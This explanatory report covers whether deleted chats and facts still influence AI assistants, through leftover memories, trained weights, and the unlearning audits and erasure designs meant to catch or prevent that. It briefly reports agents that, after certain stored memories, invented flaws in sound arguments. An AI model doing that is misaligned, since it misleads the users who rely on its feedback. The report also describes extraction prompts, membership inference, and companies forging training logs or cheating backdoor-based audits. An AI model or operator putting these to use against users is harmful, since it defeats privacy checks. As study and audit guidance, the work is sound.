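Asking a model to forget something isn't a substitute for deleting it. Yao and colleagues told agents to forget a fact and then tried six kinds of question. In every episode, at least one kind got the agent to reveal the fact. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget worked in at least 87% of episodes.

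Xie and colleagues never called a delete function, because they wanted to know whether the systems would act on a user's words alone. Their results therefore don't cover mem0's own delete command. They do suggest a fix that a developer could make without changing the model. The surrounding software could detect the user's request and call the delete function itself. Goel and colleagues' framework already includes an agent that does this, deleting the memory before the model replies.

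## Detecting influence that outlasts the deleted words

A search for a deleted fact finds only records that state all or part of it. The fact can still affect an assistant after all those records are gone. A model may be able to infer it from what remains, such as a user's diet from a month of tofu recipes. Answers, preferences and plans that the fact shaped may also stay in memory and influence new ones, even if they don't reveal the fact. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, lists this residual influence as untested for the editable memory systems it covers. Three studies from September and October 2026 have begun to test it.

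### Working out a secret from ordinary records

In one case from *MemCut*, a user asks an assistant to forget that the finance chief's wife owns a firm their company hired. The system deletes the message that says so but keeps four other records: a contract with the firm, Arden Advisory; a filing that names Nina Shah as Arden's owner; a record of a dinner hosted by Ravi Shah and his wife Nina; and a staff list that names Ravi Shah as finance chief. The secret can still be worked out by combining these records, though no single one reveals it.

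The benchmark contains 456 such secrets. The researchers designed them by hand, had GPT-6 turn the designs into dialogue and checked every message. The secrets are in 15 invented conversations that last one to three months and average about 2,900 messages. A typical secret has eight supporting messages, each in a different session, which can be combined in about 16 ways to reach the answer. Deletion has to break every combination, which means removing three well-chosen messages on average.

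The researchers measure recovery in two ways. First, they ask about the secret through the assistant's own search, which shows what the assistant would still bring up. Then they skip the search and give the same model every surviving record that came from the supporting messages, which shows what someone could still work out from the memory. The question offers four answers and the option to decline, and the model must choose correctly with the answers in both orders. Guessing can't explain the results, because the model recovered no secrets from the question alone, from the best single supporting message, or from a conversation without the disclosure and its support.

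The next table gives the share of secrets recovered, as a range across four models. "Disclosure deleted" means the system removed the message stating the secret and everything derived from it. In the last two columns, the system also searched for related messages, and a model chose ten more to delete.

| Memory design | Disclosure deleted: own search | Disclosure deleted: surviving evidence | Ten more deleted: own search | Ten more deleted: surviving evidence |
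| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text, searched by message | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
| Raw text, searched by session | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (raw text and daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem (merged summaries only) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

A tester who only asked the assistant questions would be badly misled. In the first design, the assistant seemed to have forgotten roughly 90% of the secrets after the extra deletions, but the same model could still work out more than 40% of the secrets from the surviving records.

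The extra deletions failed mainly because the search for related messages missed the evidence. In the Arden case, the 20 messages most similar to the deletion request included only two of the seven supporting ones. The other five shared names with the request but few other words, so irrelevant records, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel, ranked above them. When the researchers widened the search to 50 messages, the model deleted both records showing that Nina was Ravi's wife, and the secret could no longer be worked out.

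These rates show that the request to forget the fact fails, even though deleting the message nearly meets the never-exposed standard. A system that had never received the disclosure would still hold the same contract, filing and dinner. The test conditions made recovery easier, since the researchers made every secret derivable from other records and picked out the right ones for the model. Nobody knows how often real chats contain such records. But ChatGPT already has a background process that goes through past chats, and a process like that could plausibly connect the records and save the secret as a new memory.

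A user can run a rough version of the second measurement on a live product. After deleting the disclosure, they can export the remaining chats, give them to a model with no memory of the user, and ask it for the disclosed fact. This shares the chats with whoever runs that model, so it is safer to use an invented history or run the model on the user's own computer.

### Replies that carry a fact forward

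The assistant's remaining replies can also reveal deleted information. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Olga Ohrimenko of the University of Melbourne gives the example of a user who mentions living in Paris and then asks about other things. Even with the two messages that match "I live in Paris" deleted, a reader can deduce the location from two later replies. She found the same problem in Gemini after deleting individual prompts.

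Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't prevent this influence. In another example, the model saw only the last five messages. By the eighth message, the statement about Paris was out of range, but the eighth message drew on the fourth, a reply that had drawn on the statement.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, sits between the user and the model and records which earlier messages went into the prompt for each reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply whose prompt contained it, then every reply whose prompt contained one of those replies, and so on. If each prompt included the previous exchange, as is common, deleting one message would remove the rest of the conversation. DeLLM therefore adds at most five earlier messages to a prompt, chosen for their relevance.

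She tested it on 100 invented people, each described in ten statements, and asked it to delete one statement about each person. Accuracy on the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models with no memory. Models that kept the whole conversation and were only told to forget still answered 96% to 98.5% correctly.

In a second test, with 40 facts about two fictitious authors, DeLLM after deletion still answered 27.5% of the questions correctly with one model and 37.5% with another. Guessing accounts for this, because the same models scored 32.5% and 35% with no memory.

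DeLLM uses its record of prompts to trace a message to the replies it influenced, so it misses separate evidence of the same fact. If the user also wrote "I usually run next to river Seine", DeLLM would not link that message to the one about Paris, because neither produced the other. It would also miss the contract and the dinner in the Arden case for the same reason. *MemCut* tests this kind of evidence, which would exist without the disclosure.

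### Choices shaped by a forgotten preference

Asking an assistant about Paris can't detect influence that appears only in its other behavior. Yao and colleagues tested for such influence by having agents choose between two nearly equivalent providers after the user had ruled one out and then withdrawn that preference. They ran 30 such episodes, each with the providers in both orders.

Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the provider in 32% of choices. After the researchers deleted the preference from memory, the agents avoided the provider in 100% of choices, the same rate as with no deletion. Telling them to forget the preference made no difference either. When the researchers removed the original message but kept the summaries and plans made from it, the rate was 80%. The agents never stated the withdrawn reason, so if the researchers had only searched the replies for it,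 every method would have appeared to work.

The 80% rate corresponds to a residual influence (the share of a memory's effect that remains after deletion) of 0.71. A tester who assumed that an agent with no preference would choose each provider half the time would have calculated 0.60. Testers therefore have to measure the never-exposed rate, even when it seems obvious what it would be by chance.

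Replaying the agent's run without the preference was the method that worked. The software logs every input and what the agent produced from it. When the user withdraws a preference, the software finds the step where the preference entered, restores the agent's state from just before that step, and feeds in the later inputs again with the preference removed. The agent then writes new replies, summaries and plans. After the replay, the agent avoided the provider in 32% of choices, the same rate as the agent that had never seen the preference. With the randomness fixed, the two agents' outputs matched word for word in all 450 samples.

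Replay requires fewer steps when the unwanted input came late in the session. If a session has 100 steps and an unwanted preference entered at step 90, the agent has to redo 11 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method must redo at least that many steps to exactly match an agent that never saw the preference.

Their guarantee has an exception for conversations. Replay reuses the user's later messages unchanged, although she might have written something else if the assistant had not known her preference. Someone who replied "great, more like that" to a lentil recipe would not have said it about a roast chicken. Replay also can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

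Other studies suggest that testers should look beyond the subject of the deleted memory. *The Memory Trap* (2026) compared fresh sessions with and without memories of harmless interactions, such as users asking an agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores. These memories led to unsafe or unreliable behaviour in situations they were not meant to cover. For example, after dealing with users who had been hurt by uncritical feedback, agents invented flaws in sound arguments. A tester who deleted such a memory and then asked only about feedback preferences could miss any such effect that remained.

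An agent's past runs can also pass on an influence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that retrieve a flawed past run as an example, repeat its error and store the new run, which can mislead them again. According to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an error in old notes can reach new ones even when the agent does not reuse the old notes directly, because they shaped the runs on which the new notes are based. *Memory Contagion* (2026) found that a bias, such as a preference for long answers, spread mainly through the content of stored memories rather than through how the system retrieved them. All three papers studied errors or biases, not deleted facts, so they support the idea that influence can persist this way but do not show how often it defeats deletion.

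### A test with 600 meal requests

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she is vegetarian and receives meat-free recipes for a month. She then deletes the saved memory and the chat where she mentioned her diet, but the recipes remain in other chats. The following test, with invented figures, would show whether her diet still affects the answers.

The tester prepares three groups of accounts, in which a meat-free diet was never mentioned, mentioned and kept, or mentioned and deleted. All the accounts make the same recipe requests during the month. The tester leaves ChatGPT's replies as they are, even where they differ, because copying the meat-free recipes into accounts that never mentioned the diet would hide the influence being tested. Each group then gets the same 200 new requests, such as "Plan a quick dinner for Tuesday", and someone who doesn't know which account an answer came from marks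 whether the meal contains meat.

| Group | Meat-free suggestions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never exposed | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Kept | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Deleted | 92 of 200 | 46% |

The deleted accounts get meat-free suggestions 16 percentage points more often than the never-exposed ones. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 25 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the tester can be fairly confident that some influence remains. The memory originally added 50 points, so the residual influence is 16 / 50, or 0.32. The size of that influence is much less certain, with an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.49.

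The result doesn't show where the influence comes from. The tester could prepare a fourth group and delete the old recipe chats there too. If the rate fell to about 30%, those chats were probably the source. If it stayed near 46%, the tester should look for another stored copy or a derived memory.

Answers from one account tend to resemble each other, so the tester also has to decide how to spread the requests across accounts. The next table shows the effect on the interval around the 16 points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same account.

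| Accounts per group | Requests per account | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% interval, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 7 to 25 |
| 40 | 5 | 143 | 5 to 27 |
| 20 | 10 | 105 | 3 to 29 |
| 2 | 100 | 18 | −15 to 47 |

With two accounts per group, the same 600 answers can't even show that the deleted accounts differ from the never-exposed ones. Twenty accounts per group is a workable compromise. The tester won't know the real correlation until they have some data, but they can allow for it by recalculating the result many times from random selections of whole accounts. Xie and colleagues estimate their uncertainty this way, using whole dialogues.

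A model update during the test can produce a false result. Suppose an update makes ChatGPT suggest meat-free dinners 10 points more often to everybody. If the tester finished testing the never-exposed accounts before the update and started on the accounts with deletions after it, the update could account for 10 of the 16 points.

To prevent this, the tester should run all three groups side by side. With 20 accounts in each group, every account can get one request a day for ten days, in random order. An update then reaches all the groups on the same day, and the tester compares the groups day by day. Because companies sometimes release updates to some accounts first, it also helps to use many accounts and assign them to groups at random. If the gap between the kept and never-exposed accounts changes suddenly, an update has probably altered how ChatGPT uses memory, and the tester should report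 the results from before and after the update separately.

To keep ten days of dinner plans from becoming memories, the tester can use personalized temporary chats, as for recall checks.

### How far erasure should reach

The never-exposed standard lets a company keep anything that the user's other messages would have revealed. In *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025) propose a similar rule for databases, under which nobody should be able to infer more about a deleted value than they could before someone entered it.

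Their rule is stricter than the three-account test in one respect. Suppose a database holds a person's area code, 949, and later records that they live in Irvine, where the code must be 714 or 949. If the person deletes the area code, the city still narrows it to those two. The rule requires the database to delete the city too, because that inference was not possible when the area code was recorded. If the city had been recorded first, it could stay. The three-account test would let the city stay in either case, because a never-exposed account would also contain it.

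The database rule could delete the tofu recipes the vegetarian user requested after mentioning her diet but keep the ones she requested before, which she would probably find arbitrary. The rule also needs a list of which values reveal which others, and chat histories don't come with one. Chakraborty and colleagues found that five data sets needed few extra deletions on average, but chats may need more because almost any message can hint at something else.

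*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which deleted data must not have influenced anything else the company stores, unless the user deletes that too. To meet it, the company would have to track where each user's data goes. Even then, according to the paper, users can create connections that no company could trace.

Deleting everything that hints at a fact can also remove many other facts. Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a simpler method that deletes every message similar in meaning to the request, using 20 of her invented people. At a fairly low similarity threshold, the simpler method left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable and reduced accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. When it removed enough messages to delete as thoroughly as DeLLM, that accuracy fell to 25.8%. DeLLM kept all of the other facts in the main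 test, but they were separate statements with little connection to the deleted one.

In *MemCut*, about 64% of the extra messages that the model chose to delete were not evidence for the secret, averaged over three memory systems and two models. In one comparison, doubling the extra deletions from 10 to 20 removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret but lowered recovery only from 52% to 51%. Searching more widely and still deleting 10 lowered recovery to 40%, with slightly fewer irrelevant deletions. The benchmark doesn't measure how much worse the assistant became at other tasks. Even a correct deletion may remove information the user still needs, such as the contract with Arden.

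An assistant can also lose access to memories it should keep without deleting them. When Xie and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the whole conversation, including requests to forget certain facts, it failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, 66 of them by replying that it didn't have the information. LangMem, by contrast, deleted unrelated facts, such as a street address. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it answered only 20% of the questions about such facts correctly, though it also remembered poorly when nobody had asked it to forget anything. A test that counted only successful forgetting would have rewarded both failures.

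Keeping the underlying records and suppressing only the conclusion would avoid these losses. One user in the same benchmark asks the assistant to forget how long they have lived in their home, and the assistant passes if it keeps the address and moving date but no longer works out the length of time. However, suppression depends on the model withholding the conclusion every time. When questions prompted the models to piece together a forgotten fact from related ones, no system avoided doing so more than about 37% of the time.

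Extra deletions can also reveal information. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, describe an employee who deletes a salary. If job title and team predict salary only in the higher bands, a database that also deletes those two fields reveals that the salary was probably high. They also point out that later data can make a deleted value inferable again. If the vegetarian user asks for more tofu recipes next month, ChatGPT may infer her diet again, so a tester who repeats the meal test should give the never-exposed accounts the same new requests.

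For ordinary users, the never-exposed level is the most sensible default, with the option of a stricter one. Ohrimenko suggests that before deletion, the system could show the user the matching messages and the replies derived from them, and explain why each is listed. The user could then choose to delete a recipe because it reveals their diet, or to keep a contract they need even though it reveals something they wanted to hide.

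## Checking whether deleted chats remain in a trained model

Every copy traced so far is outside the model. If a model was trained on a chat, deleting all those copies doesn't undo the changes to its weights. Undoing them would require unlearning, which removes the effect of particular data from a trained model, and no memory control does this.

Comparing matched accounts can't detect the problem either. Each account has its own memory, but accounts that use the same model share its weights. If training on a chat about the Tamarind Larks, the invented choir, changed those weights, it changed them for the never-exposed account too. The test needs a comparison model trained on the same data without that chat, which only the company could produce.

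### When companies train on chats

OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. Anthropic used to train on Claude chats only if users opted in, but it has since moved to an opt-out system (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so adding a message to an old chat can make it eligible for training.

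For ChatGPT, the table draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, *What if I want to keep my history on* and *US privacy policy* (2026). For Claude, it draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and *Is my data used for model training?* The Gemini column follows the privacy pages Google updated in spring 2026.

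| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to opt out | Settings > Data Controls > "Improve the model for everyone" | Settings > Privacy > "Help Improve our AI models" | Turn off Keep Activity |
| What opting out covers | New chats | New chats, and future training on stored ones | Future chats |
| What the company may still train on | Whole conversations that the user rates | Conversations that the user rates or that safety systems flag | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of chats |
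| Chat deleted before training | Erased within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it for training | Not used for future models | Deleted, but Google keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years |
| Chat deleted after training | Not stated in these policies | Stays in training runs under way and in finished models | Not stated in these policies |

According to Anthropic's last entry, opting out of training does not remove what a model has already learned, though many respondents in the UK survey by Malki and colleagues believed that it does.

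OpenAI's policy makes an exception for de-identified chats, so deleting a chat may not remove a copy that OpenAI has already prepared for training. OpenAI doesn't promise in the policy to leave that copy out of later training runs. Anthropic also de-identifies training data and may keep it for five years, but it promises not to train future models on deleted chats. It presumably has a way to match a deleted chat to its training copy so that it can keep that promise.

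Turning off Keep Activity, Google's opt-out, also disconnects Gemini from apps such as Google Workspace. Google can still use chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. All three companies say they don't train their models on temporary or incognito chats, although feedback can be an exception.

### Looking for a planted detail in a new model

Suppose a tester mentions the Tamarind Larks in an account with training turned on, then deletes the chat. When a new model comes out, the tester opens a different account, with no history, and types "The choir that rehearses at 19:10 is called the". This is an extraction prompt, which gives the model the beginning of a text to see whether it completes it. If the model supplies the name, and the name has never appeared elsewhere, the chat almost certainly entered the training data.

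Even finding a deleted chat in a trained model would not prove that the company broke a promise. It may have trained on the chat before the tester deleted it, as Anthropic's policy allows, and companies don't tell users when they train on a particular chat. heise's *Opt-out required* reports that, according to Anthropic, models released at the time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. A tester may therefore have to repeat the question with every new model for two years or more.

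If the model doesn't supply the name, the tester learns very little. The company may not have used the chat for training, or may have removed the name first. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they filter personal or sensitive information. The model could also have been trained on the chat without learning the name well enough to repeat it.

A tester who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words can look for weaker traces. The tester picks a five-digit door code at random, plants it in a sentence, and later compares the probabilities the model assigns to each of the 100,000 possible codes in that sentence. If the model was not trained on the planted code, the code's rank should be random, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the top 100. A rank that high would therefore be good evidence that the model was trained on the code, even if the model never wrote it out.

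A company could also find the planted details. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a dishonest company can cheat checks based on backdoors. In these checks, users plant a hidden trigger in their data and later test whether the model still responds to it.

### How well membership inference works

Membership inference is a way to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, without needing the model to recite it. A model tends to assign a slightly higher probability to a text it trained on than to a similar text it didn't. It is hard to know how probable the text would have been if the model hadn't trained on it. LiRA, one of the strongest methods, estimates this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the tested model resembles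 in its behaviour on that text.

Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. LiRA worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the chance that the method scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5. Hayes and colleagues also warn that methods that need less computation because they avoid training reference models are brittle.

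*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a higher figure for a larger model. Its method scores only the words the model was least confident about. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a medical dataset, and their method had an AUC of 0.74. It caught 12.4% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, more than twice as many as the next best method caught in that comparison. On other datasets, two newer methods often did better when few false alarms were allowed.

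Suppose those error rates applied to ChatGPT and a user thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI had trained on her cooking chat. A positive result would raise that to about 93%, but a negative one would lower it only to 47%, because the method misses seven out of eight training texts. If she started from a 1% chance, a positive result would raise it only to 11%.

In practice, she would probably do worse. Fine-tuning on one specialized dataset is likely to leave clearer traces than training on a single chat within a commercial model's vast training data. She can't see the probabilities behind ChatGPT's answers or train her own reference models. She would also need to have saved the exact text of the chat before deleting it.

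### Auditing an unlearning method from the inside

A developer can run a much stronger test. Sarmasarkar and colleagues randomly choose half of a set of candidate data batches, train a model on the chosen batches and the rest of the data, then use the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches. An auditor who sees only the resulting model guesses which batches were used in training, and may skip the uncertain ones. If unlearning worked, about 10 out of 20 guesses should be right on average. If the auditor consistently does better over repeated runs, it means that traces of the removed data remain.

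They convert the score into a lower bound on ε, a standard measure of how far an unlearned model can differ from one that never had the data. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any outcome a tester might look for,

**P(outcome with the unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with the never-exposed model)**

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0, the two are indistinguishable. At 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier with one than with the other, and at 50 the guarantee is practically empty.

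In tests on the CIFAR-100 image collection and text by Shakespeare, methods without a mathematical guarantee often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. These methods included training the model to do badly on the unwanted data and training it further on everything else. Two methods with a guarantee had very small lower bounds. One of them, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier version of the model and continues training without the unwanted data.

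Bounds that large cover many batches at once, and the highest possible bound grows with the number of batches, so they don't measure how much of a single chat survives. Small bounds show only that this audit detected no failure, not that unlearning worked. The formal analysis of rewind-to-delete also covers only training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers normally train large models on small batches. The audit requires repeating the whole process many times, which would be extremely expensive for a model the size of ChatGPT's.

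The results are a reason to be cautious about methods that look successful in ordinary tests. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model to be as uncertain about deleted medical data as a randomly initialized network would be. They report less leakage and over 90% accuracy across their benchmarks. But a model can become uncertain on the questions used for unlearning and still answer them when they are reworded. Later training might also restore the information, so a tester should vary the questions and repeat the test after every update.

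### Why the weights can't prove that a record is gone

Even someone with a complete copy of the weights may not be able to tell whether a record helped produce them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training can produce the same weights with or without a given record.

Their argument relies on the averaging done in training. At each step, the software takes a small batch of records, calculates how each one would change the model's weights, and applies the average change. If a batch has two records that would move a certain weight by 2 and by 4, the weight moves by 3. Two other records that would move it by 1 and by 5 produce the same step. If every batch containing the user's record could be replaced by one without it that produces the same step, the same model could have been trained without that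 record.

Under many definitions, a model has unlearned a record if its weights are close to those that training without the record could produce. Training with the record could produce such weights too, so a company could leave the model untouched and correctly say, by that standard, that it had unlearned the record.

A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without a deleted chat. The log lists the batches of training data and the intermediate versions of the model, and an inspector checks it by recalculating training steps. Because computers round numbers slightly differently, the inspector has to accept small errors. A company could therefore take the real log and replace each batch containing the chat with a batch without it that produces nearly the same step, which Thudi and colleagues call forging.

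Larger batches make forging easier, because averages over many records vary less. If σ² is the variance of the step that a single record produces, and b is the number of records in a batch, then the chance that a random batch's step is at least a distance t from the overall average is at most

**σ² / (b × t²)**

Doubling the batch size halves this limit. Two large batches are therefore likely to produce steps close to the average, and so to each other, even if they share no records. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Using batches of 1,000 images, they found substitutes that reproduced a step with an error of about one millionth. They conclude that the most a company can prove is that it followed a suitable unlearning procedure, and that it can prove this only if outsiders can inspect how it did so.

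One objection is that a possible history may be extremely improbable. A company that picks batches to imitate a user's record is not training as it would have if the record had never existed. The guarantee based on ε avoids this problem because it concerns how likely each result is, not just whether it is possible. Thudi and colleagues accept that such guarantees are rigorous, but note that somebody must still check that the company ran the guaranteed method.

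Later work has made forging look much less practical. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the rounding errors that occur when someone honestly repeats a training step, in several kinds of network, including the transformers behind today's assistants. The errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who set a sensible tolerance would catch them. They also describe a stricter reply by Baluta and colleagues, who argue that an inspector should accept no error at all. That can work if the original hardware and software are still available, but they often aren't. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that batches capable of forging a step are extremely rare, and that a forger would have to use highly unusual data, which statistical tests might detect.

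These replies weaken the attack, but the conclusion about what to audit still holds. To catch a forged log, an inspector needs the log, the intermediate models and the training data, and must confirm that the final model in the log is the one the company offers to users. Whether regulators can demand this access is a legal question. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it carried out the unlearning procedure without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known kinds of forging. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that the "as if retrained" standard generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead.

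### What one user can conclude about one chat

If the vegetarian user's assistant still plans meatless dinners after she deletes the cooking chat, leftover memory is a far more likely explanation than training. Her diet is too common to trace to that chat, since any model has learned about vegetarians from many other texts. An answer would be stronger evidence of training if it came from a stranger's account and contained something only the user had ever written, such as an invented name.

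Without such a leak, her settings and the dates are better evidence than the model's answers. If she had opted out before the chat, gave no feedback on it and triggered no safety review, it should not have been used for training under the companies' policies, though she can't verify this. If training was on, a chat she deleted within an hour is less likely to have reached a training run than one she kept for a year, but she can't find out whether it did. To keep a future chat out of the model's weights, she can opt out or open a temporary chat before she starts typing.

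## Building deletion that reaches derived memories

Removing a chat from a trained model is difficult, but developers have far more control over memory stored outside the model. They can build that memory so that deleting a message also deals with the summaries, facts and embeddings made from it. The table lists four ways to handle a deletion request, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Repair | What it assumes | Evidence for an auditor |
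| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the record | No other copy matters | A confirmation that the command ran |
| Delete all recorded descendants | The system recorded the sources of every memory | The lineage, and a log of what the system removed or rebuilt |
| Replay without the input | The system logged every input and can repeat its own steps | A log and saved states from which the auditor can repeat the replay |
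| Destroy the encryption keys | The system recorded everything the model saw, and nobody kept the old master key | Encrypted files that the auditor can try to open with the current keys |

The order is rough because replay and key destruction solve different problems. Replay comes closest to producing an assistant that never received the information, but it leaves old files and backups unchanged. Destroying keys makes the copies in backups unreadable, but it can also remove many memories the user wanted to keep.

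### Deleting only the record

Much memory software doesn't even delete the record. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), it usually forgets by making older memories gradually less likely to come up, and the right question can still retrieve them. Where users can delete a memory themselves, the summaries and embeddings made from it remain.

Function names can also mislead developers. SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories* describes a default "forget" command that only retires a memory, and erasing it takes a separate command. Supermemory's *Forget a memory* describes a similar function that marks a memory as forgotten without permanently deleting it. Both companies document this clearly, but a developer who connected a delete button to either function would leave the text in the database.

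Mem0, the company behind the mem0 software, tells developers that a successful deletion returns the status code 204, and that data in logs, backups and training pipelines must be erased separately. It recommends creating memories for a test user, deleting them and confirming that a search finds nothing. This is a sensible first test, but the version of mem0 that kept deleted text in its history table would have passed.

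A search may read a deleted entry without returning it. *Beyond Private Training* (2026) points out that when an index only hides deleted entries, the software still compares them with the user's question on nearly every search, then drops them from the results. The paper proposes checking whether an entry is deleted before comparing it.

### Removing everything made from the record

To go further, the system needs to record what each memory was derived from. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that first withdraws every memory recorded as derived from the deleted item, so that the assistant can't use any of them during repairs. The system then tries to rebuild each one from the remaining sources. It returns a rebuilt memory to use only if that memory passes a set of checks and any memories it depends on have also been repaired.

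Suppose Alice deletes the message with her door code, 74200. The system withdraws the day's summary, the saved fact and the profile entry. It rewrites the summary from her other messages, then the profile entry from the new summary. The saved fact has no other source, so the system does not restore it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on records of agents using tools and doing long tasks. After a deletion, six existing memory systems, including mem0, left 70% to 90% of the affected items in use. MEMOREPAIR left none, which its design guarantees if the lineage is complete. It could rebuild only 22% of the candidates in one data set and 5% in the other. The rest often could not be made without the deleted source.

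The more useful experiment removed links in the lineage at random. With 0.5% of links missing, 8.6% of the affected items stayed in use. That share rose to 17.7% with 1% missing and 61.8% with 5% missing. These figures are close to what one would expect if finding each item required about 19 intact links. The share rises this fast because a missing link hides both a memory and whatever the system later made from it. The zero recovery after this kind of repair in *AfterDeleteBench* also depended on complete records.

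Some descendants of a memory are actions, which a system can't simply delete. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that classes each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible. If an action is reversible, the system logs an obligation to undo it. It records irreversible actions, such as a refund the agent has already issued, as escaped effects. It also logs every repair.

Deletion is harder when a memory has several sources. Wang and colleagues count how many other items each memory depends on or supports, and their system keeps shared memories that still have valid sources, so deleting one message doesn't erase a summary of 30. But that summary may still contain the door code unless the system rewrites it, so rebuilding it is safer than keeping the old text. *MemCut* also shows that unrelated messages can still reveal a secret after the system has removed the disclosure and everything derived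 from it.

### Replaying the session

Yao and colleagues prove that replaying a session without the unwanted input gives the same result as never having seen it, under three assumptions:

- The model produces the same output whenever it gets the same input, which requires fixing any randomness.
- Everything the agent received afterwards would have been the same without the deleted input.
- The agent has taken no irreversible action since then.

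In their tests, which used fairly short sessions, the agent had to reprocess 133 tokens on average with replay, compared with 1,235 when it started over. When they instead cut the deleted text out of the model's cached calculations, the agent still leaked the information in up to 93% of episodes, because later calculations had already used it. Its actions were also less like those of an agent that had never seen the text than if they had deleted nothing.

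An auditor who has the log and the saved states can repeat the replay and compare the results. However, the original log contains the deleted input, so an operator who keeps that log as evidence still holds the information. If the operator removes the input from the log, the auditor can still check that the remaining inputs lead to the agent's current state, but can no longer see what was removed.

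### How Linera ties the keys together

A common way to delete data from backups is to encrypt it from the start and later destroy the key. The encrypted copies remain, but nobody can read them. If every item has its own key, though, destroying the key to Alice's message does nothing to the summary, which has a different key. Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues published in November 2026, makes the summary's key depend on the message's key. It works in four steps:

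1. **Record what the model saw.** When the model writes a memory, Linera lists every message and memory in the prompt as a parent of the new one. It doesn't try to work out which of them the model used.
2. **Compute a key.** A message's key comes from a master key and a random tag that identifies the message. A derived memory's key comes from the keys of all its parents, together with a value that the master key gives for the memory's own tag.
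3. **Encrypt the text.** Linera stores the encrypted memory beside a readable list of its parents.
4. **Delete by changing the master key.** The new master key can still produce every other message's key, but not the deleted one's. Without that key, nobody can compute the summary's key, and without the summary's key, nobody can compute the profile entry's.

In symbols, the key k of an original message with tag t is

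**k = F(S, t)**

where S is the master key and F is the function that turns tags into keys. The key of a derived memory with m parents is

**k = HKDF(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ … ‖ kₘ ‖ F(S, t); I)**

Here k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys, ‖ joins them end to end, and I is a label that includes the memory's tag. HKDF is a standard function for making keys, and nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards. If any parent's key is missing, the input is incomplete and the memory stays locked.

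The master key can lose the ability to produce a single message's key because F works like a tree. Suppose there were only four tags: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The root value produces one value for the branch starting with 0 and another for the branch starting with 1, and each of those produces two message keys. To delete message 01, Linera discards the root value and the value for branch 0. It keeps the key for 00 and the value for branch 1, which still produces the keys for 10 and 11. The real tags have 32 binary digits, so each deletion adds at most 32 values to the master key. Re-encrypting everything that remains shrinks the master key again.

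Linera encrypts embeddings in groups, using a key that depends on every embedding in the group. When a user deletes something, the software rebuilds the affected groups without it, and older copies of those groups become unreadable.

Ameur and colleagues call the guarantee lineage-complete forward-secure erasure, and define it as a game. An attacker picks two texts of equal length, and the system stores one of them, chosen at random, as a memory. The attacker can see every encrypted file the system ever writes, including old versions, and can add other memories and request deletions. After the system has forgotten the chosen memory or something it was made from, the attacker also gets the current master key and must guess which text the system stored. The attacker's advantage is

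**|2 × P(correct guess) − 1|**

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The guarantee holds if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage meaningfully above 0. Ameur and colleagues prove this for Linera under standard assumptions about its cryptographic parts.

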